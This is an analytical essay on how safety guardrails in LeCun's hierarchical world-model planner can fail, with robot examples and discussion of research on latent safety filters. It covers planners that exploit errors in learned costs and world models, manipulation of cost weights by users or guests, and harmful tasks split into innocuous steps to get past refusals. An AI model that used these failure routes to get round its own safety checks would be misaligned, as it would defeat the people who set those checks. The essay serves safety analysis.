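The hierarchical planning diagram in LeCun's Harvard slides attaches guardrail costs to the predicted states on both levels, and the slide says that these "ensure safety at every level." His 2022 diagram of the same planner shows no guardrails.

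There is a good case for putting guardrails at each level, because different dangers are visible at different levels. An upper level can predict that a route leads into a storm three hours from now, while a lower level can detect the cyclist who is about to pass the taxi door. Engineers who work on vehicles and robots also recommend this. *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving vehicles in which each layer has its own definition of safe operation. The top layer treats a pedestrian as somebody with priority and leaves physical geometry to the layers below. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a similar division in robotics, with forbidden goals at the top and collision avoidance at the bottom.

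An abstract plan also can't cause physical harm until the agent carries it out through actions at the lowest level, so a harmful plan has to get past the guardrail at that level too. The description there is the most detailed, and the planner gets a new observation after every action or two. If the upper level's description leaves out a child in a corridor and its plan sends a robot that way, the lowest guardrail can still detect the child.

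*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) shows how effective a check at the lowest level can be. It tests a single planning level using LeWorldModel, the type of JEPA that *H-JEPA* puts at the bottom of its hierarchy. The planner had to park a simulated tractor and trailer without hitting anything, leaving the permitted area or jackknifing. Without a shield, it broke one of these limits in 34.4% of runs. The shield keeps only the parts of a plan from which the vehicle can still stop safely, with a margin for errors in the world model's predictions. With the shield, violations fell to zero and successful parking rose from 60.4% to 82.3%. There were no violations in 288 shielded runs across three parking tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

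This is encouraging for LeCun, although the shield is a hard constraint and his guardrails are costs. The shield also took extra work that isn't in his slides. A JEPA's internal description doesn't necessarily contain distances or angles in a form that a guardrail can use, so Kim and colleagues trained two more models on labelled data, one to recover the vehicle's motion and one to mark the unsafe areas. Guardrails at every level would probably need similar models for each level, and they could use only the information that level's description still contains.

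### Detail that the upper level has dropped

A planner can predict some harms only if it both represents the scene in detail and looks far enough ahead. For example, a care robot brings an elderly man a mug of hot tea, sets it on a low table and leaves. Five minutes later, his two-year-old granddaughter wanders in and pulls the mug over. The lower level predicted only the first few seconds, when the mug was stable and nobody was near it. The upper level predicted far enough ahead, but it represented only that the tea had been served, not the height of the table or the child in the next room. The guardrails at both levels therefore returned zero.

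*H-JEPA* contains evidence about which details disappear at higher levels. One of its test environments has four rooms, a dot that the agent controls, and a second dot that wanders about and jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. The researchers tried to recover both dots' positions from the model's description at each level. They could recover the agent's position accurately at every level, but the second dot's position became harder to recover at higher levels. Training had removed what the model couldn't predict over the longer period, which could include details that matter for safety, such as the movements of a toddler.

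The comparison is limited because the researchers deliberately made the second dot irrelevant. It could neither bump into the agent nor affect the task. If it could have blocked a doorway, knowing its location would have improved predictions of the agent's position, and training would probably have preserved some of that information. But an accident that happens after the robot has left the room doesn't affect the robot's movements, so training would create no pressure to represent it.

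In the data on handling objects, the upper levels kept almost all the detail. The researchers link this to how similar the features are in speed. The fastest-changing features in those data change only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as the slowest, compared with 3 to 13 times in the environments where detail disappeared.

The loss was worse with real robot videos, in which the room, lighting and objects change from clip to clip. The model learned to represent the room, which is easy to predict, and left out the moving robot arm. Its plans were useless until the researchers also trained it to infer the action taken between two successive states, which forced it to keep track of the arm.

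LeCun suggested a general version of this remedy in 2022. A designer can add outputs to the model that must predict particular quantities, so that training preserves the information needed to predict them. For the tea, the designer could require every level to represent hot liquids within a child's reach and whether a child is in the home. An upper-level guardrail could then catch the problem. It would have to penalise the chance of an accident, because nobody can predict where the child will be in five minutes. However, the designer would have to think of hot liquids and every other hazard of this kind in advance.

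A cruder solution is a lower-level guardrail against ever leaving a hot drink on a low table. It needs no foresight, and parents of small children follow similar rules. But the robot would follow it just as strictly in a home without children.

Safety information may also weaken or vanish as it passes from each level to the one below, according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of safety in robotic manipulation. The review recommends labeling each constraint the planning layer introduces, so that later layers can tell whether it concerns meaning, geometry, timing or physical limits. These labels would help when the upper level has information about the child that the lower level lacks. In the tea example, the upper level didn't have that information either.

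### Four doses of one gram

A guardrail can have all the detail it needs about each step and still miss a harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose a care robot has to keep a patient free of pain during the day, using a painkiller with limits of 1 g per dose and 3 g per day. The upper planner sets four subgoals, which are to have the patient comfortable at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. The lower planner meets each one with a 1 g dose. The guardrail compares each dose with the 1 g limit and returns zero, so by evening the patient has taken 4 g, which is 1 g over the daily limit.

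Applying the guardrail to the entire path, as LeCun proposes, doesn't solve this. If dᵢ is the size of dose i in grams and the guardrail returns any excess over 1 g, its total for the day is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \max(0,\; d_i - 1) = 0, \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} d_i - 3\Big) = 1.$$

The penalty on each of the four doses is zero, so the sum is zero. The daily limit needs its own function, on the right, computed from all the doses together. A penalty on every gram would grow with the total, but it would also discourage the first dose, which the patient needs.

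Replanning makes this worse because LeCun's total cost F covers only the states that the agent predicts from that point on. When the robot replans at 8 p.m., F leaves out everything it gave earlier in the day.

The remedy is to include the running total in the state. If the predicted state shows that a fourth dose would bring the total since this morning to 4 g, a guardrail can penalise that dose like any other danger. LeCun's agent has a short-term memory that could supply the total, but the memory would have to include the tablet that the patient's daughter gave him at lunch and the same ingredient in his cold medicine. The counting period also matters, because if the total resets at midnight, the robot could give three doses in the evening and three more before dawn.

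If only the lower level has the total, the robot will stop at 3 g, but the patient will have no painkiller for the night. If the upper level could also predict the total in the morning, it would plan four doses of 0.75 g.

The nearest thing to a test comes from Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, who built an agent with safety terms on two levels and a budget for the whole episode. An upper policy proposes subgoals and a lower policy pursues them. During training, a cost model estimates how likely each subgoal is to be safe, and a world model lets the agent check imagined moments along the way. The researchers found that judging the subgoals with the cost model alone was not sufficient. They therefore trained another function, Q, to predict the costs still to come before the end of the episode, and adjusted its weight λ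 by comparing Q with the budget d:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + Q - d)$$

The weight rises as long as the predicted cost is over budget. On long navigation and manipulation tasks, the agent consistently stayed within its budget across training runs, while earlier methods failed to solve the tasks. This supports LeCun's view that safety terms on several levels can work together in a learned hierarchy. But training builds the safety terms into this agent's policies, whereas LeCun's planner would apply guardrails each time it plans.

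The formula would also need to change before it could handle medicine. Before the first dose, Q is 4 and exceeds the budget of 3. After the first dose, only 3 g are still to come, so Q is within the budget even though the plan would still bring the day's total to 4 g. A robot that starts its shift at noon would not detect the problem. Comparing Q with the remaining budget would fix this. Q also discounts later costs, as is usual in reinforcement learning. If each dose counts for 80% of the one before, four doses come to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.95, and the plan passes even before the first dose.

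Researchers have found a comparable weakness in language-model agents, which may refuse a harmful task but complete it when it is split into harmless-looking steps. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* observes that developers of such systems rarely state how the safety properties of different layers should combine.

In the dosing example, control over the configurator's subgoals could be enough to cause an overdose. Someone who can make the configurator issue "comfortable at 8, noon, 4 and 8" doesn't need to change the guardrail's weight.

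### A subgoal with no safe route

Sometimes the guardrail does register the danger, but the planner accepts the penalty because the subgoal matters more in the sum. Say the robot has to deliver medicine, and a patient with a walking frame is blocking a narrow corridor. The upper level can send the robot across the ward or have it give the medicine to a nurse. With invented costs, the options are:

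| Upper level's choice | Upper-level cost | Lower level's plan | Lower-level cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the ward | 1 | Squeeze past the patient | 6 (guardrail) | 7 |
| Cross the ward | 1 | Wait | 8 (missed subgoal) | 9 |
| Give it to a nurse | 3 | Go to the nurses' station | 1 | 4 |

A greedy planner chooses to cross the ward, because 1 is less than 3. The lower planner then squeezes past the patient, because 6 is less than 8. As in the kitchen knife example, the weights determine the choice, and a guardrail weight 50% larger would have made the robot wait. The lower-level guardrail detected the danger and penalized it, so adding guardrails of the same kind at that level wouldn't help.

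Joint optimisation would help here, because it compares the total costs and picks the nurse. But if the nurse were busy and that choice cost 7 on the upper level, its total would be 8, and the joint planner would squeeze past the patient too. It chooses a safe alternative only if that alternative has a lower total cost than the unsafe plan.

The upper level lacks the information that its subgoal has no safe route. In Zhang and colleagues' planner, the lower level sends nothing back up. They list such feedback as a possible improvement, but for precision rather than safety. Frequent replanning doesn't replace this feedback. *H-JEPA*'s planner starts afresh after every ten simulation steps, but if the corridor is still blocked and the upper level's description doesn't include the patient, it will choose much the same subgoal again.

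Gorbov and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their upper policy could learn to choose subgoals that were safe in themselves but lay behind an obstacle, so the lower policy had to find a long way round. They therefore added Q, which gives the upper policy an estimate of the cost of reaching the subgoal. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a related failure in a two-level planner built on LeWorldModel. When the upper level could search freely, it found subgoals that scored well in its own predictions but were poor targets for the lower level. Keeping the search close to abstract actions from the training data reduced the problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a subgoal that cannot be executed "a model-induced fiction." A guardrail that checks only whether the target state is safe would approve many such subgoals.

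How much a subgoal specifies also matters. Director's goals fix every part of the internal state, and Hafner and colleagues suggest letting the manager specify only the parts that are relevant at the time. "Medicine at bed 4" leaves the robot more safe ways to succeed than a subgoal that also dictates its exact position and speed. *H-JEPA* allows some of this freedom by comparing the lower level's predictions with the subgoal in the upper level's terms, which leave out fine detail. The same loss of detail that hid the mug of tea can therefore make it easier to find a safe route to a subgoal. A designer has to balance this benefit against the risk of missing hazards, and the right balance will differ between tasks.

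A configurator that sets subgoals can increase the penalty for behaving safely by picking a subgoal for which every safe route is slow. A stricter deadline had the same effect for the cooking robot.

A shield like the one Kim and colleagues built would handle the corridor better. It would reject the plan to squeeze past the patient however highly the subgoal was valued, so the robot would wait and deliver the medicine late. But the shield checks physical limits such as collisions, so it would not block four doses of 1 g.

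## Guardrails that misjudge a plan or are never consulted

A guardrail can fail even when its cost function has full weight and the agent plans on a single level. The cost function can only score the description of the world it receives, which may be wrong or leave out the danger. In reactive mode, the agent acts without using the cost function.

### A child missing from the state

The configurator also adjusts perception and the world model. LeCun writes that only a small part of what the agent perceives matters for a given task, so the configurator primes perception to extract that part. The world model then predicts in terms of task-relevant information. These two modules supply the input to the intrinsic cost. LeCun doesn't discuss what this means for guardrails, but it follows from his design that a person missing from the state adds nothing to the cost.

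Suppose the configurator sets up the kitchen robot to chop vegetables, and perception keeps only the knife, the board and the carrots. The state then doesn't change when the child walks up. A guardrail that penalises the knife only when a person is within reach returns 0. Cutting has a cost of 4 and waiting has a cost of 9, so the robot cuts however large u is. The cruder guardrail, which penalises any use of the knife, would still make it wait with u at 2. A more precise guardrail is usually better, but it depends more on what perception includes in the state.

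LeCun could reply that "relevant" includes whatever the guardrails need, and a builder could require the perception module to represent people during every task. Such a rule seems sensible, though he doesn't state one. He also writes that the gradient of the cost can pass back through perception for learning. A builder who used that gradient to train perception to lower the cost would reward it for leaving out the child.

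Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested a safety check on a planner's state that omitted an obstacle. The planner steered a ball through a maze, using a type of JEPA that LeCun helped to develop. The obstacle was a block in the maze, in view of the camera. The researchers trained a classifier to reject dangerous pushes based on the planner's state, then tested it on 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the position of the block, which made the same push dangerous in one and safe in the other.

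The classifier told none of the pairs apart. It rejected the push in both scenes 484 times and accepted it in both 116 times. The camera images showed the block, but the world model's training did not require it to keep the block in its state. When the researchers also trained the world model to predict danger, the classifier still separated only 10% of the pairs. A separate encoder trained on safety labels alone told 86% apart from the same images. Overall figures can hide this failure, since the original classifier accepted about 2% of all dangerous pushes but 15% of those where the block was the danger.

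Mootz and colleagues also point out that any function of the planner's state gives the same output for two scenes that share a state, so if one scene is dangerous and the other safe, the function is wrong about one of them. This applies to both cost terms and classifiers, and changing a cost term's weight doesn't help. But the experiment had no configurator, and the world model omitted the block in general, not for one particular task. The experiment therefore shows how a missing hazard affects a safety check, but not how often a configurator would cause a hazard to be omitted.

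Sometimes a guardrail fails because its sensors don't detect the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. With only a colour camera, the filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. When an infrared camera was added, it succeeded in every trial.

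In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle full of rice. The camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one, because the camera images didn't show whether the bottle was full. With a touch sensor added, the model made this mistake for only one movement. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy also found that using infrared data only in training made the robot safer when it later ran on the camera alone, but also more cautious. The builder therefore has some control over what information perception learns to keep.

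When the state does contain the danger, a learned safety check can work well. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a safety policy that worked from images kept a simulated robot safe from 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a policy with access to the robot's true state.

### Acting without the cost

According to LeCun, an agent in reactive mode still scores its current state and stores the score in memory, but does not use it to choose an action. Even with the guardrail at full weight, the child's presence could therefore affect the score while the robot kept cutting. A designer could use the score to trigger an alarm or a switch to planning mode, but in LeCun's description the agent only stores it.

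Much of the agent's behavior could happen in reactive mode. The agent can plan only one complex task at a time, but in LeCun's design it can run several trained policies at once. If a robot used a trained policy to chop carrots while planning how to answer a question, the guardrails would apply only to the answer.

In LeCun's notation, an agent that trains a policy to copy its plans minimises

$$D(\check{a}[t],\, A(s[t]))$$

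where ǎ[t] is the planned action at step t, A(s[t]) is the policy's action in the same state, and D measures the difference between them. The cost weights affect the planned action but aren't an input to the policy. Suppose the robot practises for a month with u at 1 and often plans to cut beside the child. If someone then restores u to 2, the planner will wait, but the policy will still cut.

LeCun doesn't discuss this consequence of his design. He does let the configurator modulate the policy for each task, so a builder could make the policy depend on the current weights. The builder could also discard every policy the robot learned under the old weights, but the robot would then have to relearn its skills.

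The same persistence can be useful. Reactive mode preserves the guardrail setting from the time of practice, whether good or bad, so a policy trained with u at 2 will keep waiting even if someone later lowers u to 1, at least in situations like those the robot practised in.

### A critic trained on old weights

The critic can preserve an old setting too, since its training record holds weighted costs. In the simplest version that LeCun describes, it retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost that the agent recorded some time δ later, then adjusts its prediction to reduce the squared error:

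$$\| IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \|^2$$

Here τ is the time of the past state. The best prediction for a state under this rule is the average of the costs that followed that state, including costs recorded under different weights.

Suppose the robot would use the knife after the period the planner simulates, so only the critic can account for the cost. The critic's records contain a cost of 6 from periods when u was 2 and a cost of 3 from periods when u was 1. If a share p of the records comes from the low-weight periods, the critic predicts a cost of 6 − 3p. Adding the earlier task costs gives a total of 10 − 3p for cutting and 9 for waiting, so the robot plans to cut once p exceeds one third. This can happen even when u is back at 2 and most of the records are sound.

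Replanning limits the damage, because once the knife comes within the simulated stretch, the guardrail itself adds the full 6 and the robot stops. The critic's error matters most for dangers the robot has to avoid early, such as carrying a heavy pot into a crowded room with nowhere to put it down.

LeCun also allows the critic to learn from states that the agent imagined while planning, so any errors in the world model enter the critic's training. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studied safety critics trained this way. The world model learned from 1,500 simulated drives, and Cao and Bansal then added a slippery zone that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. Existing safety filters reacted too late, and the car hit an obstacle.

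Some of those filters checked for errors. One compared the critic with its own training target, but the mismatch score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because both numbers came from the same faulty model. Another looked for disagreement among several predictors, but they all made much the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal instead compared each predicted state with the next observation and made the filter more cautious as the gap grew, and their car avoided the obstacle.

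On a real robot arm that sometimes missed the bin when throwing a tomato, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative when the camera images arrived late. LeCun's agent could make the same comparison, since it observes the world after every action or two. This would reveal bad predictions, but a critic trained on old weights could still underrate a danger that the world model predicted perfectly.

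### Byrnes's argument about learned guardrails

An engineer can write a rule about knives and distances by hand. LeCun also suggests intrinsic cost terms for people's feelings, with a low cost when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans and a high cost when they are in pain. A builder would probably have to train these terms.

Byrnes describes how that might work, while stressing that he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans feel joy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. The builder trains a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freezes the network and puts it in the intrinsic cost.

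A terrible situation could get an excellent score from this network. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they praise it constantly. He thinks something like this is fairly likely, though he doesn't say the AI would follow this exact plan.

Byrnes's technical argument is that the agent would rely on two learned judgements in unfamiliar situations. The frozen network would have to score situations unlike the frames that people rated, and the critic would have to predict those scores for plans unlike anything the agent had tried. Learned systems often make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. The planner would also be searching for plans that score well, including those that do so only by mistake. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI gets good scores from films of happy people, starts making its own films and finds that certain odd textures raise the score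 enormously.

A guardrail's rare errors matter more when the planner searches many plans. Suppose, as an invented example, that a guardrail wrongly gives a cost of 0 to one unsafe plan in 1,000. An agent that considered a single unsafe plan would almost never get it past the guardrail. A planner that scored 9,000 unsafe plans would find about nine that passed, and it would prefer those nine to the others. Raising the guardrail's weight wouldn't help, because multiplying a cost of 0 by any weight gives 0.

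Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but he thinks the obvious versions would also stop the AI from learning new things or doing research. He worries most about AIs that can invent technology, because they have so many options to search. The planner in a kitchen robot with a few hundred sensible movements has much less room to find errors.

A commenter replied that the intrinsic cost receives the internal state that perception and the world model produce, not raw sensory data, which complicates some of Byrnes's scenarios. The paper does describe it this way, and an odd texture might never affect the score if perception discards it. Byrnes answered that both problems would remain, although the first might become less severe.

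He added that the ratings could become harder to get right, because the internal state includes how the AI is thinking about a scene. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the correct rating may depend on which of the two the AI is representing, and people can't easily read that from the state. Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the states into text. That could help the raters, but the translations could be wrong for unfamiliar states.

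Byrnes has the stronger argument. Reading states instead of pixels may remove some errors, but perception and the world model are also learned, so the planner can exploit their errors too.

### Planners that exploit errors

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners whose cost is computed from a world model's internal state, as it would be in LeCun's design. In each of 30 rounds, their standard planner sampled 300 action sequences and used the 30 with the lowest predicted cost to guide the next round. The researchers carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it worked. In a task that involved getting through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 rounds, the success rate was 28%.

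In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%. Scores based on the model's own predictions distinguished failing plans from working ones little better than chance.

For the wall task, the researchers traced the problem to the training data, where the recorded positions changed only half as much as the images showed. Correcting the records raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 82%. Without that correction, the researchers reached 76% by adding a check that infers actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions don't match. Replanning also helped, as the standard planner solved 88% of the wall problems with shorter searches and a second plan, nearly the same as with the check.

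The costs in these tests measured only the distance to a goal, so Tian and colleagues did not show a planner getting past a guardrail. But a guardrail's cost would be computed from the same predicted states. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot's arm will stay clear of the child, even a perfectly written guardrail returns a cost of zero. Replanning also protects less against injury than against a missed doorway, because a second attempt can't undo the injury.

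*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a prediction error that hid a danger. The world model's training data contained no examples of the robot entering a particular failure region, so the model wrongly predicted that the robot would jump straight from there to a safe place. A safety filter that relied on this prediction underestimated the danger.

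Better training data would reduce such errors, but probably never to zero. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. However, the two policies may differ very little, and it may be that neither is dangerous. The paper also derives a safe planning horizon, within which a relaxed version of exploitation can't occur. Shorter plans would therefore be safer in this respect, but they would miss slow harms such as the mug of tea left within a toddler's reach.

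Another option is to give the planner less freedom to search. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses trained H-JEPA models mainly to judge proposed plans, with only short corrections to the proposals, and reports better control without changing the world model.

A flawed cost function can mislead the planner even when the predictions are perfect. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) let their planner use the true simulator, so any failure had to come from the learned score. They trained the score on people's choices between pairs of short clips. The planner began its search from a policy that imitated demonstrations, and this policy opened a drawer in 10 of 10 runs when used without the planner.

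A gentle search opened the drawer in 20 of 20 runs using a score trained on 300 pairs that one of the researchers had labelled. A harder search, which puts more weight on the best-scoring plans, left it shut in all 20. The labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where the labeller had a preference. Searching improved on the policy when the planner used the true score, but in this case a policy that ignored the cost did better than a planner that relied on a flawed one.

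This experiment is the closest of these to Byrnes's scenario, because the planner searched against a frozen score learned from human judgements. It supports his claim that search can exploit such a score, although the result was a shut drawer rather than an injury. More labels may help. With 2,000 computer-generated labels, hard search became safe on the drawer task, but it still cut the true score by two thirds on a plate-sliding task.

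Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how far the learned score can mislead the planner:

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \sigma_e \, s$$

Here Δ̂ is the improvement over an average candidate plan according to the learned score, and Δ is the true improvement. σₑ is the spread of the score's errors across the candidates, and s measures how strongly the planner favours its top plans. An error shared by every candidate is harmless because it doesn't change the choice. If the planner weights all candidates equally, s is 0. If it picks the single best of 256, s is about 16, so with an error spread of 1 point, a plan that looks 3 points better than average could be 13 points worse. The result holds for any learned score, including a guardrail's.

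Their safest remedy is to limit the search according to the estimated size of the errors. To estimate it, they ranked 100 pairs of the planner's candidate plans by their true results. For a real robot, a person would have to do this ranking. With this limit, the planner kept 86% to 94% of the original policy's performance on the drawer and plate tasks. The method can't detect a bias that the score shares with the person who ranks the plans. If the designers of a care robot never thought about hot drinks on low tables, they would probably also overlook them when ranking plans.

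## Which people could set the weights

Other costs can outweigh even a guardrail that scores every plan correctly, so its protection also depends on who can affect the weights. Someone has authority over a weight if they are entitled to decide what it should be. They have access if they can change it themselves, for example through a control panel. They have influence if something they say or do leads the configurator to change it.

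A person often has authority over a robot's settings, access to them, or influence on its behavior without having the other two. A mother is entitled to decide how careful a robot should be around her child but may have no way to change its settings. A repair technician with a login can change them but has no right to. The child has neither authority nor access, but the robot may behave differently when it hears the child cry.

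Suppose one company designs a kitchen robot and another rents it to families. AMI Labs may well divide the work like this, since its first partner is a separate company and, according to Observer, it is aiming at fields as different as industrial process control, wearable devices and health care. An ordinary arrangement might look like this:

| | Authority | Access | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
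| Designer | Chooses the cost terms and what others may change | Full, at least until the robot is sold | Builds and trains the configurator |
| Rental company | Whatever its contract and the law allow | Only if the designer provides settings | Gives the robot its jobs and standing instructions |
| User | Clear for the task, unclear for safety | Probably none | Makes requests all day |
| Guest or passer-by | None | None | Speaks, moves or leaves things where the robot can see them |

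LeCun doesn't discuss any of these roles, so the entries are guesses about a product. His paper bears most directly on the last column.

### What follows from the paper's silence on permissions

In LeCun's design, the configurator takes input from all the other modules, but he gives no rule about which inputs may affect which settings. He writes that the configurator prepares the agent for "a task to be executed," but doesn't explain how the task reaches the configurator or who may assign it.

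The configurator takes input from perception, so anything the robot sees or hears could affect how it sets the cost weights. If the user's spoken requests also arrive through perception, they reach the configurator the same way as a guest's remarks or a voice on the radio. The configurator would have to identify the speaker and determine whether that person's wishes should count. People's influence would then depend on what the configurator responds to, which might have little to do with their authority.

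A guest may still be unable to set a guardrail's weight. The configurator might use speech to choose subgoals but not to weight guardrails. LeCun also never says that the other modules are the configurator's only source of input, so a builder could give the owner a separate channel. He doesn't discuss permission rules, but that doesn't mean he opposes them. He leaves the design of most modules open, and few readers would expect a position paper on how machines could learn to cover user accounts. The published design doesn't specify whether a guest can influence the weights, so the builder has to decide.

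A guest might be able to influence the robot without controlling the configurator. LeCun suggests that a robot could find praise rewarding, which in his terms means that praise lowers its intrinsic cost. If guests cheer whenever the robot works fast, its critic could learn to predict a lower intrinsic cost from working fast, even though the configurator's weights stay the same. LeCun doesn't specify whose praise should count.

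### Vendrov's analysis

In *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* (2022), Ivan Vendrov calls the configurator especially critical for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He concludes that it is the only way people can change the agent's motivations, because it modulates the agent's costs. If he is right, somebody could corrupt a good agent through the same component that people would use to correct a badly motivated one.

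The "only" in Vendrov's point is slightly too strong. LeCun lists other ways to specify an agent's behaviour, including having it watch expert teachers and infer the objective they seem to be pursuing, which produces a new critic term. A cook who demonstrates recipes could therefore give the robot a new motivation without going through the configurator. Vendrov's point holds with that correction, because the configurator would still set the new term's weight, which determines how much the cook's lesson counts against everything else.

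Vendrov also expects safety to depend mostly on the people who deploy the agent. They decide how much power to give it, how far ahead to let it plan and how carefully to check its plans. He thinks LeCun's architecture makes checking easier because the agent plans explicitly. If people can learn to read the world model's internal states, they can look for catastrophic outcomes in a plan before the agent carries it out.

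He worries about the price, citing a rule of thumb from computer systems that each extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much. By that rule, going from 99% to 99.99% would multiply the cost by 100, and he suspects that AI safety could be even more expensive. A rental company that pays for the checks would therefore have a reason to stop checking early, and it might also have access to the weights.

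One reader replied that the most important question is whether the agent is trying to cause a catastrophe. That may be true of very powerful agents. For the kitchen robot, Vendrov's emphasis seems better, because the robot is only trying to make dinner and the danger comes from how people have set it up.

### Adjustable and fixed guardrails

People can correct a guardrail that is wrong only if they can adjust it, and whoever controls the adjustment can also weaken it.

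Suppose a pan catches fire while the family is in the kitchen, and the robot could put the fire out by quickly sliding a lid over it. One guardrail penalises fast movements near people and another penalises closeness to fire, so both push the robot away from the stove. If the guardrails are fixed, the robot stands back and the pan keeps burning. The family would be safer if someone could lower the weights on both guardrails for ten seconds.

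A designer could add an exception for pan fires, but only after thinking of them. Guardrails that involve people's feelings would be harder to get right. Byrnes accepts that LeCun's design might lead to controllable and even kind AI, but only if researchers solve a hard technical problem with the intrinsic cost. Freezing the intrinsic cost before they solve it would make the mistake permanent.

LeCun's ban on external modifications presumably applies only while the agent is in use, so the designers could correct a faulty guardrail in the next version. If so, they would still have power over every guardrail, as would anyone who controlled their updates. Making the guardrails fixed therefore takes control away from the user and the rental company and leaves it with the designers. That is probably an improvement most of the time, because the designers know what the weights do. But they aren't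 present in an emergency such as a pan fire, and a bad update would reach every robot at once.

The dilemma is more serious for some guardrails than for others. A robot almost never has a good reason to run someone over, and engineers can test whether it would, so making that rule permanent has little downside. Empathy is much harder to define and test, so a first attempt at it would probably need correcting. A malicious person would also want to turn it down. The dilemma is therefore worst for broad guardrails, and LeCun wants to build his agents around two of them.

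### "Objectives we give them"

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that people would be "history" unless AI had something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own proposal. In the post, quoted by Crest Africa, he wrote that engineers should hardwire AI systems to act only towards "objectives we give them, subject to guardrails." The two main guardrails would be "submission to humans" and empathy. LeCun compared such hardwired objectives to instincts in animals and people.

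LeCun also wanted many simpler rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes one against swinging an arm around near people, "especially if you're holding a kitchen knife." This rule depends on whether people are nearby, so it suits a kitchen better than the general discomfort with dangerous tools in his 2022 paper.

In its strongest form, LeCun's position is that users give the agent its tasks, designers hard-wire its guardrails, and no request can remove a guardrail. In a July 2025 talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said the system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails." He contrasted this with a language model, which gets its objective from a prompt. He considers a prompt a very weak way to specify an objective because its effect depends entirely on the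 model's training. His position also offers an answer to the worry about guests and radios, since a stranger's words could at most give the robot a new task, which it would still have to carry out safely.

This works if no task can outweigh a guardrail. The 2022 equations don't guarantee that, because they add both to the same sum. LeCun told the same audience that designing or training the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem," but he considered it feasible.

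The clean division also assumes that the people giving the orders agree. "We" could mean the designer who wrote the guardrails, the rental company with its standing instructions, or the user who wants dinner. "Submission to humans" has the same difficulty. LeCun gives no formula for it, but in his architecture the simplest version would be a cost for disobeying people:

$$S = \sum_{p} w_p \, d_p$$

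Here dₚ is 1 if a plan disobeys person or company p and 0 if it doesn't, and wₚ is how much that party's wishes count. Suppose the rental company, with a weight of 3, forbids knives within reach of a child, and four guests, with a weight of 1 each, tell the robot to keep chopping. Stopping would have a cost of 4 and chopping a cost of 3, so on this term alone the robot chops. If the company's weight were 5, the robot would stop. A drive to submit to humans therefore doesn't settle conflicting orders until somebody decides how much each party's orders count, and that person has considerable power over the robot.

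Submission is most valuable when someone wants the robot to stop. A builder could let anyone in the room stop it. This would usually only delay its task, but it could do harm if, for example, a guest stopped the robot while it was bringing somebody an inhaler.

Empathy would help protect people who give no orders, such as the child. But the robot would also empathize with the user, who is upset that dinner is late, so it would still have to weigh one person's feelings against another's. According to The Decoder, Hinton thinks trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, and he wants superintelligent AI to care for people as a mother cares for a child. It would then matter less who gives the orders, but people would depend more on the AI's judgement and find it harder to overrule.

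LeCun's comparison of AI with aircraft is a better model for deciding who controls what. In the July 2025 talk, he said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up. Engineers made jet engines reliable over decades, and he expects AI to become reliable in the same way, starting with systems about as clever as a rat or a cat. In Seoul in October 2026, according to 박, he went further, saying that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

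The moderator of the 2025 talk, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, objected that aviation is among the world's most regulated industries, while AI had almost no regulation. LeCun disagreed, saying that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already needs careful testing and government authorisation, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small. His answer is reasonable for those products, and a robot with a knife would presumably need the same kind of testing and authorisation as driver assistance.

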